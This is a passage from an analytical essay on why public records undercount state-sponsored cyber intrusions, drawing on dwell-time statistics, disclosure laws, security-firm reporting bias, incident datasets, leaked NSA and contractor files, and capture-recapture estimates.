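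The overall median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, but the 2025 figure for espionage was 122 days. Comparing 122 with 146 is inexact, because the 2015 figure includes criminals, and spies that year may well have stayed longer than 146 days. There may have been a real improvement against spies, but it was probably much smaller than the tenfold fall.

A case that came to light in 2026 is a harder test of the idea. The security firm Sygnia found that Velvet Ant, a group with links to China, had spent nearly a decade inside one organization's internal network. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* describes how the group replaced the programs that check passwords on the organization's Linux machines with altered versions. These worked normally, but they also accepted a secret password and could record other people's passwords.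 They produced no unusual log entries, so there was little to trigger an automatic alarm.

SecurityBrief UK reported that the earliest traces dated from 2016, so Velvet Ant was inside for most of the decade in which the median fell. Most systems in the affected part of the network had no internet access, and Sygnia warned that defenders who assume a network is isolated can feel safer than they are. We cannot estimate a detection rate from one organization, but the case shows that better tools across the industry did not guarantee discovery there. Another late discovery in 2026 was spying software that had stayed hidden for half a decade, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets*.

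Attackers have also moved to devices that defenders monitor less. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spying groups that target routers and the devices that remote staff connect through. These devices usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. From a router, an intruder can read passwords and other data as they pass through, without touching the better-monitored machines. Monitoring on laptops can therefore improve a great deal without making such a group easier to find.

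Recent intrusions cannot yet show how long intruders stay hidden, because the statistics for 2025 include only the shorter stays among them. An intrusion that began in 2024 and stays hidden for ten years will not enter the figures until 2034. A fairer comparison would group intrusions by the year they began and give each group the same number of years to be discovered.

Defenders have probably become much better at catching criminals and hurried spies. But Mandiant's figures would look almost the same whether defenders noticed half or one in 20 of the operations in which a top-tier state takes its time over one target. A falling median dwell time is therefore not a reason to assume a higher *d* for these operations.

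## Which detected intrusions are made public

Victims, security firms and governments publish some of the state intrusions they detect and keep others private. Their choices determine the third factor in *d*, the chance that someone publishes an intrusion already recognised as a state's work.

### What the law makes victims disclose

The most common disclosure laws protect personal data. Every US state requires organizations to tell people when someone steals data such as their Social Security numbers, and the European Union's data protection law gives organizations 72 hours to report most personal-data breaches to a regulator. Some state attorneys general post the notices online. A spy who copies the design of a jet engine usually triggers none of these laws, because the theft exposes no customer's personal data, and the factory keeps running.

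Under a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (SEC, 2023). An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable shareholder would probably think it important. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the intrusion, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably.

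The SEC's rule covers stolen secrets in principle. The SEC wrote that harm to a company's competitiveness can be material, and that a theft of information can be material even if its financial cost is small. Some commenters wanted companies to disclose every loss of intellectual property in a material incident, but the SEC left that to each company's judgment. That judgment is hard when the thief is an intelligence service, because a foreign copy of the product may appear ten years later or never. Managers can therefore honestly conclude that shareholders would not consider the theft important.

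The government can also postpone a disclosure. If the US Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company may wait up to 30 days, then 30 more. In extraordinary national security cases it may wait another 60, for a total of 120 days. The SEC can grant further time. A separate rule lets companies leave out anything the government has classified, with no time limit.

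F5's *Form 8-K* (2025) shows how the rule applied to a theft of secrets. F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products manage traffic on many large networks. It learned on 9 August 2025 that a state intruder had gained access to its systems. It later found that the intruder had been there for a long time and had taken parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on 12 September, and F5 filed its notice on 15 October, 67 days after learning of the intrusion. F5 had a reason to disclose the theft that many victims lack, because its customers ran the software whose flaws the intruder now knew about.

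Few companies have filed such notices. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 that had used the mandatory form by February 2025, only nine of which identified a material impact. Its May 2026 count, as reported by ComplianceHub (2026), was 29 companies on the mandatory form and 50 on a voluntary one for incidents they had not found to be material. The rule had then been in force for 29 months, so about one company a month in the whole American stock market had filed a mandatory notice. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) noted that companies filed far fewer notices than the growth in attacks would suggest, and that the notices contained little detail.

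Companies may have disclosed few incidents because few material ones occurred, but the SEC itself thought they might be underreporting. Delayed notices probably explain only a small part of the low number. About a year after the rule took effect, Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* identified one company that had disclosed asking for a delay, though others could have asked without disclosing it.

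The notices also rarely identify the intruder. EdgarTools, a data vendor that counted more filings than Debevoise, found that only one of 71 named a specific attacker. F5 blamed a state but did not say which one. An analyst counting state intrusions usually needs a second source to tell victims of states from victims of criminals.

### Reports that stay inside government

A law can require victims to report an intrusion to the government without requiring anyone to tell the public. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues the detailed rule, companies in sectors such as energy and water will have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours. According to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026), the proposed rule would cover about 316,000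 organizations.

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule on incident reporting. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Other organizations may report voluntarily, and the government can protect those reports from disclosure.

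The public will learn little directly from CIRCIA even when the rule takes effect, because the law keeps the reports confidential and allows publication only in anonymised form. CISA could still use one victim's report to warn others, who might then find the same intruder and disclose the intrusion. Anonymised totals would also help to estimate how many incidents never become public, though they would not include intrusions that the victims had failed to notice.

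New laws on advanced AI have a similar gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not normally have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state will publish anonymized summaries.

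Two more US state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might notice a theft that a developer had missed or chosen not to report. Reporting deadlines do not reveal thefts that the developer has not detected or that the law does not cover.

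### How often victims stay silent

Companies had kept quiet about serious attacks before the SEC's rule. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came to light, against 0.7% for a disclosed one, which fits the idea that managers withhold the worse cases. The paper estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

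Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, so the gap in share prices probably exaggerates the gap in severity. The study includes only withheld attacks that someone eventually exposed, so it misses any that stayed secret.

The FBI gained access to the network of the Hive ransomware group in July 2022 and watched the group's operations for seven months, so it could identify victims whether or not they came forward. When the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, announced the operation in January 2023, he said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported potential problems to law enforcement.

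Hive is a rare case in which the investigators knew how many victims there were. Surveys depend on victims to admit what happened, and public lists leave out everyone who kept quiet. The FBI's figure for how many victims reported to the police may be too low, because Hive attacked organizations in more than 80 countries and the FBI may not have known about every report to a foreign police force. Reporting to the police is also different from going public. Some victims told only the police, while Hive posted the names of some who refused to pay.

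The one-fifth figure is still a useful warning that the chance of publication may be low. The invented example that opened this subject had 400 intrusions and a 40% chance of publication, which left 36 public cases. If the chance were 20%, the same 36 cases would imply 800 intrusions. If a fifth of victims reported and only half of those became publicly known, the chance would be 10%, and the 36 cases would imply 1,600 intrusions.

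Victims of state espionage could report intrusions at a lower rate than Hive's victims or a higher one. Ransomware stops a company's computers, so its staff and customers notice, whereas a victim of espionage can carry on as normal. But a government often discovers the spying and tells the victim, so the authorities already know. Some executives may also find it less embarrassing to have been breached by a foreign intelligence service than by a criminal gang. We have no comparable count for state operations, apart from what leaked documents provide.

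### What security firms choose to publish

Much of the public detail about state intrusions comes from commercial security firms. They publish some findings for free, partly as advertising, and sell others to subscribers. Hundreds of subscribers can therefore know about an intrusion that is missing from the public record.

In *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied how security firms choose which intrusions to make public. They collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which firms had written 629 and independent research centres 71. The best known of these centres is the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates spying on activists and journalists. The researchers expected firms to favour cases with an unusual method, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker, and to neglect civil society groups, such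 as charities and campaigners, which can rarely afford expensive protection.

Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, and only 22 were mainly about them. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the Citizen Lab had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. The firms attributed 40 of the attacks on civil society to a state, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six attacks to those three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

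To check whether reporting is biased or states simply rarely attack civil society, Maschmeyer and colleagues compared commercial reports on particular attackers with counts of those attackers' targets. The Russian military intelligence group APT28 appeared in 57 commercial reports, of which 15 mentioned civil society and two focused on it. But in a phishing campaign that the Citizen Lab tied to the group, civil society made up 21% of targets and governments 24%. The security firm SecureWorks put civil society's share at 36% in another campaign. Someone who read only the commercial reports would think APT28 mainly targeted governments, armies and large companies.

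Some omissions were probably deliberate. One report by the security firm Trend Micro listed a web address containing the words "tibet news" among the traces of another group's attacks. Its description of the group's targets mentioned government, healthcare, transport and technology, but no Tibetan organization.

The study shows that the bias exists more convincingly than it measures its size. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied the case studies, and the independent centres deliberately look for attacks on civil society. Neither set of reports therefore gives the true proportions, and the researchers acknowledge this selection. The evidence ends in 2018.

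Firms' preference for reporting unusual methods matters more for judging what top-tier states can do, but there is less evidence for it. The evidence comes mainly from statements by people in the industry, including one interview, and from a few cases. In one case, the Citizen Lab described a campaign against Tibetan activists that it estimated had cost about $1,000, and no firm wrote about it. Recorded Future reported on the same attacker six months later, once its methods had become more sophisticated. Maschmeyer and colleagues say the effect of sophistication still needs systematic testing.

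Investigators plausibly prefer to publish reports on sophisticated attacks, because such reports also advertise the investigators' skill. This preference would work against the pattern in detection, where clumsy and widespread operations are the easiest to find.

### Why governments reveal some intrusions and hide others

A government has reasons to publicize an intrusion it has discovered. A public description can tell other organizations what to look for. Mascellino quotes CISA's Chris Butera as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." Naming the attacker can also support sanctions or criminal charges, embarrass a rival and persuade allies. In January 2023, for example, the FBI publicly blamed the North Korean group Lazarus for stealing cryptocurrency from the Horizon bridge, a service for moving money between blockchains.

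Governments also have reasons to keep a detected intrusion secret. Publishing it can expose how they found out, whether through a spy, an intercepted message or their own access to the attacker's computers. It also warns the intruder. An aerospace industry group told the SEC that public notices "may alert malicious actors that we have uncovered their illegal activities" when intelligence agencies wanted to keep that secret. An agency may prefer to watch an intruder for months, learn its methods and feed it false information. Officials may also classify a case to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether that was the reason.

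A government's interest in keeping a breach secret can change. The US Defense Department officially confirmed the 2008 breach of its classified networks only in 2010, when Deputy Secretary William Lynn described it in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Lynn was setting out the department's new strategy for cyber defence, and the breach had become a useful argument for it. Other breaches of classified networks may not have been useful in this way.

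Governments rarely disclose their own intrusions into other countries, so the public learns about American operations largely from foreign security firms, leaks and journalists. Governments also own many of the best-protected networks. When one of these is breached, the organization that was breached also decides whether to classify the breach, and its staff can go to prison for talking about it. The breaches that would be most useful for understanding hardened networks are therefore among the least likely to be made public.

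### What the datasets count

Researchers turn these disclosures into datasets, each with its own rules for what to include. One of the most widely used is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues. Their article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes version 2.0, which contains 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Of these, 61% are espionage, 28% simple disruption and about 11% more serious damage.

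"Dyadic" means that each incident involves a pair of states that are active rivals. The dataset therefore leaves out intrusions by criminals and by groups acting for themselves, as well as spying between friendly states. It probably also leaves out many cases like that of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi critic living in Canada whose phone the Citizen Lab found infected with spyware in 2018. That was very likely a state intrusion, but the dataset would include it only if it classed Saudi Arabia and Canada as rivals.

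The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, keeps a looser list of "significant" incidents. The Council on Foreign Relations tracks suspected state-sponsored operations. Other collections count reports or companies instead of intrusions.

| Collection | What one entry is | What gets in |
|---|---|---|
| DCID 2.0 | An operation, however many attacks it involved | Public operations between rival states, 2000–2020 |
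| Center for Strategic and International Studies | An incident | Attacks on governments, defence and technology firms, and crimes costing over $1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations | An operation or a hacking group | Publicly known activity since 2005 that someone has linked to a state |
| Maschmeyer and colleagues | A published report | Public reports on targeted attacks, 2009–2018 |
| Debevoise | A company | Cyber incident notices filed with the SEC |

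A Chinese theft of secrets from an American technology company in 2015 could appear in the first four of these collections, so adding the collections together would count some intrusions several times. One report by a security firm could cover dozens of victims, so comparing the totals is a poor way to judge which collection is more complete.

Entry rules can also pass on the biases of whoever published the case. Each DCID entry now has a news article and a technical report attached. This makes entries easier to check, but it also makes intrusions without a technical report harder to include, and security firms write most such reports. The authors say they cannot remove the bias that results from US government staff contributing to the project. They included American operations based on public attributions, some of which may be wrong.

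Totals also depend on how hard researchers look. Version 2.0 has about 63% more incidents than version 1.5, which had 266. Over the same revision, the number of recorded incidents targeting the United Kingdom rose by 333%. The new version covers more years, and attacks on Britain may have increased, but better searching could also have raised the count.

DCID records an average of about 21 incidents a year across all its countries. RAND cited a count of 231 American operations in 2011 alone, which is 11 times as many. The two sources may define an operation differently, and the 231 could include targets in countries that were not rivals of the United States. Even so, the comparison suggests that DCID includes only a small share of state operations, which is consistent with the low values of *d* in the earlier examples.

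The authors suggest using the dataset to study states' success rates. But like the rest of the public record, it contains few failed attempts, because a victim that stops an intruder often has nothing to disclose and a security firm has little to advertise.

### Who and what the record overstates

Detection and publication together give a rough picture of where the public record is extensive and where it is sparse. Parts of this picture are inferred, especially those about methods.

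| | More visible than its true share | Less visible than its true share |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Governments and large companies in rich countries; listed companies; holders of personal data | Activists; organizations in poorer countries; private companies that lose secrets; classified networks |
| Attackers | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The United States and its allies; smaller states that buy spyware |
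| Methods | Novel malware; wide campaigns; attacks that interrupt a service | Cheap phishing of obscure victims; bribed insiders; quiet theft from one target |

Some intrusions have one feature that makes disclosure more likely and another that makes it less likely. A listed company is more likely than a private one to disclose an intrusion, but if it loses only secrets, it may reasonably decide that it has nothing to report. Breaches of government ministries often make the news, but a breach of a ministry's classified network may not.

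The effect on methods is the hardest to judge, because intrusions that use novel methods are less likely to be detected but more likely to be published once detected. As an invented example, suppose a state carries out 900 intrusions with ordinary methods and 100 with novel ones. Defenders detect half of the ordinary intrusions and a fifth of the novel ones, and firms publish 10% of the ordinary cases they know about and 80% of the novel ones.

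| Method | Intrusions | Recognised as a state's work | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 450 | 45 |
| Novel | 100 | 20 | 16 |

Novel methods, the state's best, account for 10% of the intrusions but 26% of the published cases. Someone who read only the published cases would think the state used these methods in a much larger share of its intrusions than it did, and would not learn of 84 of the 100 intrusions that used them.

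## What leaked intelligence documents add to the record

Leaked intelligence documents come from the attacker's side, unlike most of the public record. An agency that breaks into a foreign ministry knows about the break-in even if the ministry never does, so its files can cover intrusions that nobody else detected, recognised or published.

Leaked intelligence files can list breaches that the victims never noticed, so they are a better guide than public breach reports to how many breaches go unreported. But a leak generally covers only one agency, which may have exaggerated its successes, and the files are available only because somebody obtained them and passed them on.

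### The 231 operations of 2011

The best-known figure, 231 offensive cyber-operations by US spy agencies in 2011, comes from a classified US intelligence budget. Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the budget to *The Washington Post*. Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, reported that nearly three-quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China and North Korea.

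"Offensive" has a narrow meaning here. A presidential directive of October 2012 defined offensive operations as those intended to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information, computers or networks. US doctrine calls ordinary spying "exploitation" and treats it separately, so the 231 probably leave out most American espionage. The budget may use the word a little differently, since the directive came after the operations. Even so, 231 is probably far too low as a total for American hacking that year.

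By the Modern War Institute's figures, DCID averages about eight incidents a year, excluding espionage, across all the rival states it covers. Two other collections are broader. EuRepoC (2023), a European database, listed 1,643 cyber incidents from January 2000 to April 2023, including those by criminals and political activists as well as states. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* counted 76 state-sponsored operations in 2019, most of them espionage.

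| Source | What it covers | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| US budget document | American offensive operations, probably without spying | 231 (2011) |
| DCID 2.0, espionage removed | Disruption and damage between rival states | About 8 (average) |
| EuRepoC | Incidents by attackers of every kind | About 70 (average) |
| Council on Foreign Relations | State operations, mostly spying | 76 (2019) |

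The last three rows are worldwide totals, so the American share must be smaller. The Council attributes 77% of the operations in its tracker to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If that share held in 2019, the other 30 countries it lists carried out about 17 operations in total. Even if all 17 had been American and offensive, they would equal 7% of the operations in the budget document. DCID's eight would equal about 3%.

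These percentages are rough, partly because they compare an average or a later year with 2011, and partly because one public entry can cover many operations. The Council's tracker dates its entry on the Equation Group, the suspected NSA hackers, to February 2015, when Kaspersky published its report on them. An American operation from 2011 that reached the tracker through that report would be part of that single 2015 entry, so an analyst looking at 2011 would not find it.

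Many offensive operations were also easy to mistake for ordinary faults. Gellman and Nakashima wrote that most affected only data or the working of a machine, for example by slowing its network connection or scrambling the results of basic calculations. Victims will usually blame a slow connection on the network rather than on an attacker, so these operations probably drop out of the record at the attribution step.

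Valeriano and Maness, two of DCID's builders, had already described this limit in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (2018). They accepted that researchers can hardly observe ongoing infiltrations or failed attempts, but argued that much of what happens between states online is overt enough to record. The budget figure fits badly with that second claim, at least for American operations. They would probably answer that they study conflict between states, and that they doubt an operation can coerce a government that never notices it. Unnoticed operations matter little for that purpose, but they matter a great deal to anyone asking how often organizations keep states out.

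### Machines entered and machines used

The same budget describes GENIE, an NSA project that broke into foreign networks and left implants, which are software or hardware that give the intruder lasting control of a machine. GENIE had active implants on 68,975 machines in 2011, but the agency made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12%.

The budget chapter itself, NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, has a further step. It sets targets for fiscal year 2013:

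| Stage | Target for 2013 | Share of implanted machines (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with an implant | 85,000–96,000 | 100% |
| Active accesses | 9,000–10,000 | About 10% |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports | 750–800 | Under 1% |

So the agency expected fewer than one implanted machine in 100 to supply anything its analysts would cite in a report. Most of the others were intrusions that had not become breaches or had not produced anything worth reporting. An intelligence official compared some implants to a window that a burglar has pried open and left for a later visit.

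Gellman and Nakashima attributed the gap to a shortage of people, because each machine in full use needed a human operator. Defenders were not the main reason. Gellman and Nakashima reported a staff of 1,870, but according to the budget chapter that was the request for 2013. In 2011 GENIE had 1,566 positions, or about one for every five machines in full use. The NSA was introducing an automated system, TURBINE, which it thought could manage "potentially millions of implants".

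These figures support the entry version of the claim that nobody can keep out a top-tier state. An agency that holds tens of thousands of foreign machines, more than it can use, does not find entry difficult in general. The figures are much weaker evidence about a single well-guarded asset. GENIE cost $615 million in 2011, or about $8,900 per implanted machine, including salaries, tools and infrastructure. RAND's scale allows up to $1 billion for one OC5 operation, more than GENIE spent that year. Some targets must have had far more than the average spent on them, but the typical machine in the count did not face anything close to a top-priority operation.

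The leak also helps check Kaspersky's assumption that the Equation Group had tens of thousands of victims. If the group is the NSA, the assumption was reasonable, because GENIE had 21,252 implants in 2008. The 500 or so victims that Kaspersky counted would then be about 0.7% of the machines that held implants in 2011 alone. Kaspersky's count covered many years and other firms may have known of other victims, so the percentage only roughly indicates how much one capable firm can see.

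### The NSA's list of other states' hackers

In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Most experts focused first on the tools for breaking into computers. Researchers at CrySyS Lab in Hungary, led by Boldizsár Bencsáth, noticed a set of scripts that searched a machine the NSA had already entered for signs of other countries' hackers.

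An NSA team called Territorial Dispute wrote the scripts, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018). Intelligence sources told The Intercept that the agency had set up the team after hackers, believed to be Chinese, stole designs for the Joint Strike Fighter from US contractors in 2007. Its first task was to catch such thefts as they happened. Later it also warned NSA operators when a rival was on the same machine, since the rival could steal their tools or get them both discovered through carelessness.

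By 2013 the scripts covered at least 45 state operations. The team gave each a number instead of a name, so Bencsáth's researchers spent a year matching the numbers to publicly known malware and groups. Some of their matches are below.

| NSA label | Probable match | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sig1 | Agent.btz, the worm from the 2008 breach of US classified networks | The Pentagon confirmed the breach in 2010 |
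| Sig8 | Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges | It spread out of control and came to light in 2010 |
| Sig16 | Flame, a spying kit that a former official called Israeli | Kaspersky discovered it in 2012 |
| Sig25 | Dark Hotel, a group that may be South Korean | Kaspersky exposed some of its hacks in 2014 |

Malpedia's *Turla*, an entry in a reference catalogue of malware, adds another match by giving SIG23 as an alias of Turla, a Russian-speaking group.

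By March 2018 the researchers had definitively identified only "a handful" of the 45 groups, though they had plausible guesses about many others. The identified share is 11% if a handful means five, and 67% if the guesses bring the total to 30. The range is wide because the NSA usually searched for only two to five signs of each group, whereas security researchers often collect dozens or even hundreds. A group could be well known to the public by other signs and still go unmatched, so the definite matches understate what the public knew.

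Dark Hotel is the clearest case of a delay between detection and publication. The order in which the team added its signatures suggests that the NSA was tracking some of the group's tools in 2011, about three years before security firms described them. The agency had found many of these rivals by breaking into the same computers, and it may have kept quiet because a warning would have revealed where it was looking.

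One name in the leaked files, "fast16", remained unexplained for much longer. It became public in April 2017 in a list of drivers (low-level programs that run inside an operating system), but SentinelLABS did not explain the sabotage tool of that name until 2026. A leaked fact can therefore be public without appearing in any database of incidents.

The share of groups matched is a poor estimate of the recording probability, *d*, because a group is much easier to discover than any one of its intrusions. Suppose a group carries out 100 intrusions and each has a 3% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public learns of at least one, and so of the group, is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The public could therefore know nearly every group on the NSA's list and still miss 97% of their intrusions. The list also omits any attacker good enough to escape the NSA, since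 it covers only rivals whose signs the NSA had learned to recognise.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. A week later they catch another 100. If 10 of these have marks, the first catch was about a tenth of all the fish, so the lake holds about 1,000. In general:

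total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists

We can do the same with intrusions when a leak lists them. Suppose a leaked file lists 60 intrusions by one state, and the public record already had 40 by that state over the same years. If eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 8 = 300. The overlap also gives an estimate of *d*, because the public knew about eight of 60 intrusions that certainly happened, or 13%.

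The analyst has to use the public record as it stood before the leak. If newspaper reports of the leaked files' contents get into the second list, all 60 intrusions will be on it and *d* will seem to be 100%.

The estimate is unstable when few intrusions appear on both lists. If, by chance, four had appeared on both instead of eight, the estimate would be 600, and with 12 it would be 200. Neither estimate would be very surprising if the true total were 300.

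The method also assumes that being on one list does not affect a case's chance of being on the other. Public datasets violate this assumption badly because they draw on the same sources. The Council on Foreign Relations started its tracker from a spreadsheet kept by the researcher Florian Roth, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' list, and a logbook published by Kaspersky. Suppose there have been 1,000 intrusions and a security firm has blogged about 100. Two researchers each build a list by taking 80 at random from the blog. About 64 will be on both lists, so the estimate will be 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100. This is the number of intrusions on the blog, and it would be the same however many others there were.

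Estimates can be too low even if the lists share no sources, because some intrusions are easier to notice than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 intrusions are noisy, with a 50% chance of being on each list, and 800 are quiet, with a 5% chance. Each list will have about 140 cases, 100 noisy and 40 quiet. About 52 cases will be on both lists, only two of them quiet. The estimate is then 140 × 140 ÷ 52, or about 377 instead of 1,000, and it misses most of the quiet intrusions, which matter most for judging the best attackers.

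An attacking agency's leaked files avoid some of these problems because they also cover its quiet work. But they can cause the opposite error, an overestimate, if they come from an unusually careful team. Suppose a state has two teams that each carry out 200 intrusions. The public learns of 2% of the careful team's intrusions and 30% of the careless team's, or 64 in total. If 50 of the careful team's intrusions leak, about one of them will be among the 64 public cases. Multiplying the leaked and public counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 50 × 64 ÷ 1 = 3,200 intrusions, eight times the true total of 400.

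The American leaks are poorly suited to this calculation. The 231 operations are unnamed, so nobody can match them against other records. Territorial Dispute identifies and counts groups rather than intrusions.

### Contractors' files from China, Russia and elsewhere

Leaks about Chinese and Russian operations have come largely from private contractors. In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Shanghai company hacks for China's police and intelligence services. *The Washington Post* described a spreadsheet in the files that listed 80 foreign targets the company appeared to have breached. The entries included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and 3 terabytes of call logs from LG U Plus, a South Korean telephone company.

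A list of names like this is far more useful than a total, because an analyst could check how many of the 80 had publicly reported an intrusion before February 2024. If eight had, *d* for this company's work would be about 10%. That figure would be for an ordinary contractor, though. Staff complained about low pay in the leaked chats, and the US Justice Department, which charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025, said the company had asked between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Those prices are far below what RAND has in mind for a top-priority operation. A company paid for each inbox it breaks into also has more reason to record its successes than its failures.

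In March 2023 a group of newspapers reported on the Vulkan files, thousands of leaked pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow company that worked for Russia's military and intelligence services. The documents described software to search foreign networks for weaknesses and a system for training staff to disrupt railways and other infrastructure. They contained no verified list of targets and nothing that tied the projects to a known attack. They are good evidence of the capabilities Russian agencies wanted, but they don't add to the count of known intrusions.

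A leak in August 2025 did name a victim. The hacker magazine *Phrack* published files that two hackers said they had copied from a North Korean spy's computer. The files included records of phishing aimed at South Korea's military counterintelligence agency. Some analysts who studied them thought the spy was more likely to be Chinese, so even the attacker's own files did not settle which state the attacker worked for.

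### How far to trust leaked papers

Officials and salespeople write many of these documents to get money. The GENIE chapter is part of a request for $652 million, so the agency had reason to report impressive numbers of implants and to stress obstacles that more money could remove. The low share of machines in full use looks like an admission, which usually makes a figure more believable, but it also supported the case for paying for automation. The 2013 figures are goals, and whether the agency met them is unknown. i-Soon had a stronger motive to exaggerate, because it was selling to customers who could not easily check what it could do.

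A list of targets can also be mistaken for a list of successful breaches. In October 2016 the Shadow Brokers published a list of servers that they said the Equation Group had hacked. According to two analyses cited in *Another Shadow Brokers Leak* (Schneier, 2016), it contained 352 internet addresses in 49 countries, with dates from August 2000 to August 2010. Press reports were cautious, and Fortune (2016) described the servers as "supposedly compromised". Even if the NSA did control them, it may have used some only to hide attacks on others. A university with a badly protected server could then appear to be the target of an operation aimed at a ministry.

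If the list is genuine, it shows American intrusions into allies, which DCID's rules exclude. Japan, Germany, Spain and Italy were among the ten countries with the most addresses.

The leaked evidence is also weakened by its age. Security experts told Fortune that the servers were about a decade out of date when the list appeared, and the GENIE figures are now 13 to 15 years old. Since then, companies have added second login steps and better monitoring, while the NSA may have expanded its automated system. These changes would have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the old figures which has had more effect.

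Someone also chooses what to leak and when. In *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, Schneier thought the thieves had probably taken the NSA's files in June 2013 and kept them secret for three years, though he noted that the date relies on file timestamps, which are easy to alter. He suspected Russia, and thought it had published the files as a signal to the US government. A rival state that publishes an agency's files will pick those that embarrass the agency and hold back those that are still useful. Interpretations of a disclosure can be just as biased. The Chinese security firm Antiy answered the fast16 research with *A Psychological Warfare to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, whose title implies that the disclosure itself was an American operation.

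Some leaks probably never become public. *The Story of Jian*, by the Israeli security firm Check Point Research, presents strong evidence that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had obtained the Equation Group's actual attack files. Governments that steal such files from each other usually have no reason to tell anyone.

The bigger problem is how few agencies the leaks cover. The public has internal figures on scale from only one top-tier state, the United States, and they end around 2013. For China and Russia it has contractors' papers, which may be a poor guide to the best government units. Agencies that have never lost their files are missing altogether. If the most careful agencies are also the most capable, the leaks will tend to understate what top-tier states can do. Some leaked papers partly fill the gap by describing other countries' work. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published an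 NSA document on the targets of Chinese hacking tools, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, keeps online as *Codename BYZANTINE HADES* (2015). But documents like this leave out any Chinese intrusions the NSA had not detected.

### What the documents show about failure and defence

The public datasets contain few failed operations. EuRepoC, for instance, includes a foiled operation only if the intruder got into the network at some point. Leaked documents could fill this gap, because an agency knows about its own failures, but so far they have done so only indirectly.

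According to the GENIE chapter, the NSA normally broke in remotely, with tools it already had, to keep down cost and risk. When "remote access is not possible", it sent people to plant hardware or altered software in or near the target, usually with help from other agencies. The budget also records the end of a one-year effort to get tampered equipment into a shipment for al-Qaeda. So the agency could not reach some targets over the internet, and some organizations forced one of the world's strongest attackers to use slower and riskier methods. The chapter does not state how often those methods worked.

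Ordinary security products also caused the agency trouble. The budget request describes antivirus software and firewalls as "ever vigilant" and able to "detect and thwart" operations. The agency wanted an extra $5.5 million to test implants against such products before using them, and another $25.1 million to buy knowledge of software flaws. This is good evidence that common defences raise an attacker's costs, but weak evidence that they keep the attacker out. If the agency finds in its own laboratory that an antivirus program would catch an implant, it can change the implant before using it, and the target never sees the version that would have been caught.

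The Territorial Dispute files record another kind of setback. One file carried the instruction "UNKNOWN – PLEASE PULL BACK" for operators who found it on a machine they had entered. An intrusion that ends this way has failed, or at least stopped early, although the victim did nothing. A state worried about exposure will give up some targets it could have kept.

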